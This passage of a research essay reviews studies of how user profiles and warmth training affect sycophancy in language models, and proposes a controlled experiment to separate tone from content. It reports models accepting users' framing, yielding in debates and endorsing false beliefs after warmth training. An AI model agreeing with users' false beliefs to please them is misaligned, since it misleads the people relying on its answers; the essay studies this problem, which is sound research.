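The personalized advice was more sympathetic but also much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In the moral judgments, sympathy also increased, but acceptance of the user's framing and the amount of responsibility assigned to the user stayed about the same. A more sympathetic tone therefore does not always bring more agreement.

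Although the average was 50.9 percent, three of the nine models accepted the user's framing more often when they had the description, including Qwen 2.5 72B at 60.2 percent. Kelley and Riedl had also rewritten the original posts in neutral language before the test, which removed much of the user's case. Real users argue for their version of events, which gives an assistant more to agree with. The increase in hedging is also a concern, because a hedge can weaken a correction without counting as agreement.

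The results were less favourable in debates. The researchers told a model to defend a position, and then a user agreed or disagreed with it. The personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4 percent of comparisons. For one model, the effect disappeared when they replaced the description with neutral text of no personal relevance, and it returned when they included only demographic details.

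Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the assistant's role. In their account, an adviser uses personal information to diagnose the user's problem, while a debating partner uses it to find common ground. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't compare the two roles on the same question. The debates also differed from the advice in subject, in prompt and in what the judge measured. The debating model was defending an assigned position, so becoming more open to the other side was not necessarily a fault.

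In longer, ten-round debates with one model, giving the model a description of the user didn't significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. It did so more often when the user's replies drew on personal experiences. Those replies contained new material, so they may have been more persuasive as arguments.

Kelley and Riedl also report that personal descriptions didn't systematically increase sycophancy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with correct answers. Whether the model changed its answer depended on the user's challenge, not on who the user was. This seems to conflict with the large losses on false facts that Hu and colleagues found, but those false facts concerned the users' own interests, while a random personality profile has little to do with an exam question.

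Relevance could also explain why someone else's profile had little effect in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. If so, a profile showing that Nora took antibiotics last winter and credits them with her recovery would do little harm when she asks about algebra, but more when she asks about her cold. The results from Jain and colleagues fit this explanation less well. They adapted their advice test from one based on Reddit disputes. A participant's profile presumably had little to do with those disputes, but agreement still rose in most of the models.

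### A learned link or a flawed recipe

The harmful results on tone have two possible explanations. First, warmth and agreement may go together in the text and ratings that models learn from, so pushing a model towards one also pushes it towards the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such a link could arise because people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to stay on good terms, or because raters may reward a warm answer over a correct one. Second, the training recipes may have changed the content of responses along with their tone, and the models learned both changes.

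The second reading fits the rubric experiment best, because the rubrics explicitly rewarded deference. Part of the warmth experiment may have the same flaw, since Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as a sign of warmth, along with empathy, informal wording and words such as "we". A response can validate a feeling while correcting a belief, but a model may not learn to do this from examples that rarely show it.

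The check on the rewritten responses was also small. The researchers compared 50 of them with their originals. Even if all 50 had kept their content, the true share of altered rewrites could be as high as about 6 percent, or more than 200 of the 3,667 responses. In some of those, GPT-4o might have removed a caveat or softened a correction, which would teach a model to agree with the user.

The evidence for a learned link comes mainly from another experiment in the same paper. The researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation, instead of training the models on warm examples. Accuracy still tended to fall, though by less and not in every test. When users stated false beliefs, the drop reached 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B. Faulty rewriting can't explain these drops, because this experiment used no rewritten examples.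 The instruction itself might explain them, if the models took a request for warmth as a request to validate the user's beliefs.

The profile experiments also suggest that the models had already learned some link, since the researchers only added information to the prompt and did no training. But that link is between knowing about the user and agreeing, not between a warm tone and agreeing. Neither link is inevitable. A matched profile barely changed agreement in Claude 4.6 Opus, real users' histories didn't significantly change it in GPT 5.1, and personalized advice became both more sympathetic and more challenging.

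The most likely explanation is that models start with some association between warmth and agreement, and a loosely controlled training recipe strengthens it. Developers of personalized rewards could remove most of the problem with better training pairs if the recipe is the main cause. But if the association is already strong in the starting model, rewarding warmth could increase agreement even with perfect pairs.

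An experiment could separate the effect of a warm tone from the effect of changed content by repeating the warmth training with checked responses. Researchers would write a warm and a cold version of each response, matched for length. Annotators would compare the claims and stated confidence in the two versions, and the researchers would discard any pair that differed in either. The warm version could acknowledge the user's feelings but could not comment more favourably on the user's beliefs. The researchers would then train three copies of each model, one on the checked warm responses, one on the checked cold responses, and one on unchecked warm rewrites like those in the original study.

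If only the copy trained on unchecked rewrites lost accuracy, the cause would be the unchecked rewriting. If the warm copy trained on checked rewrites lost about as much, the link between warmth and lower accuracy would have to come from what the model had learned earlier. An intermediate result would show roughly how much each contributes. For example, a loss of 7.4 points with unchecked rewrites and 3.7 with checked ones would mean that the lack of checking caused about half of the loss. With the original study's five models and 1,625 questions, the margin of error for each average gap would be a little over 1 point, so a 3.7-point difference would be easy to detect.

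The test should include users with true beliefs as well as false ones, to distinguish agreement from general inaccuracy. It should not add examples of warm disagreement to the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues propose such examples as a remedy, for instance responses from skilled therapists, and they may well work. But a model trained on them could become accurate even if the original link between warmth and agreement was strong, so the result wouldn't show where the problem came from. The remedy needs its own comparison, in which another copy of the model learns the same disagreements in a cold tone.

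To apply the result to personalized rewards, researchers would replace the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They would train one warmth head on the checked pairs and another on ordinary human ratings of warmth, combine each with the same quality head, and train a policy on each combination for a user who likes warm answers. If only the policy trained with the ordinary-ratings head endorsed more false beliefs, the developer would know to fix the warmth labels. If both policies did, the developer would also have to strengthen the reward for accuracy or limit how much weight a user can put on warmth.
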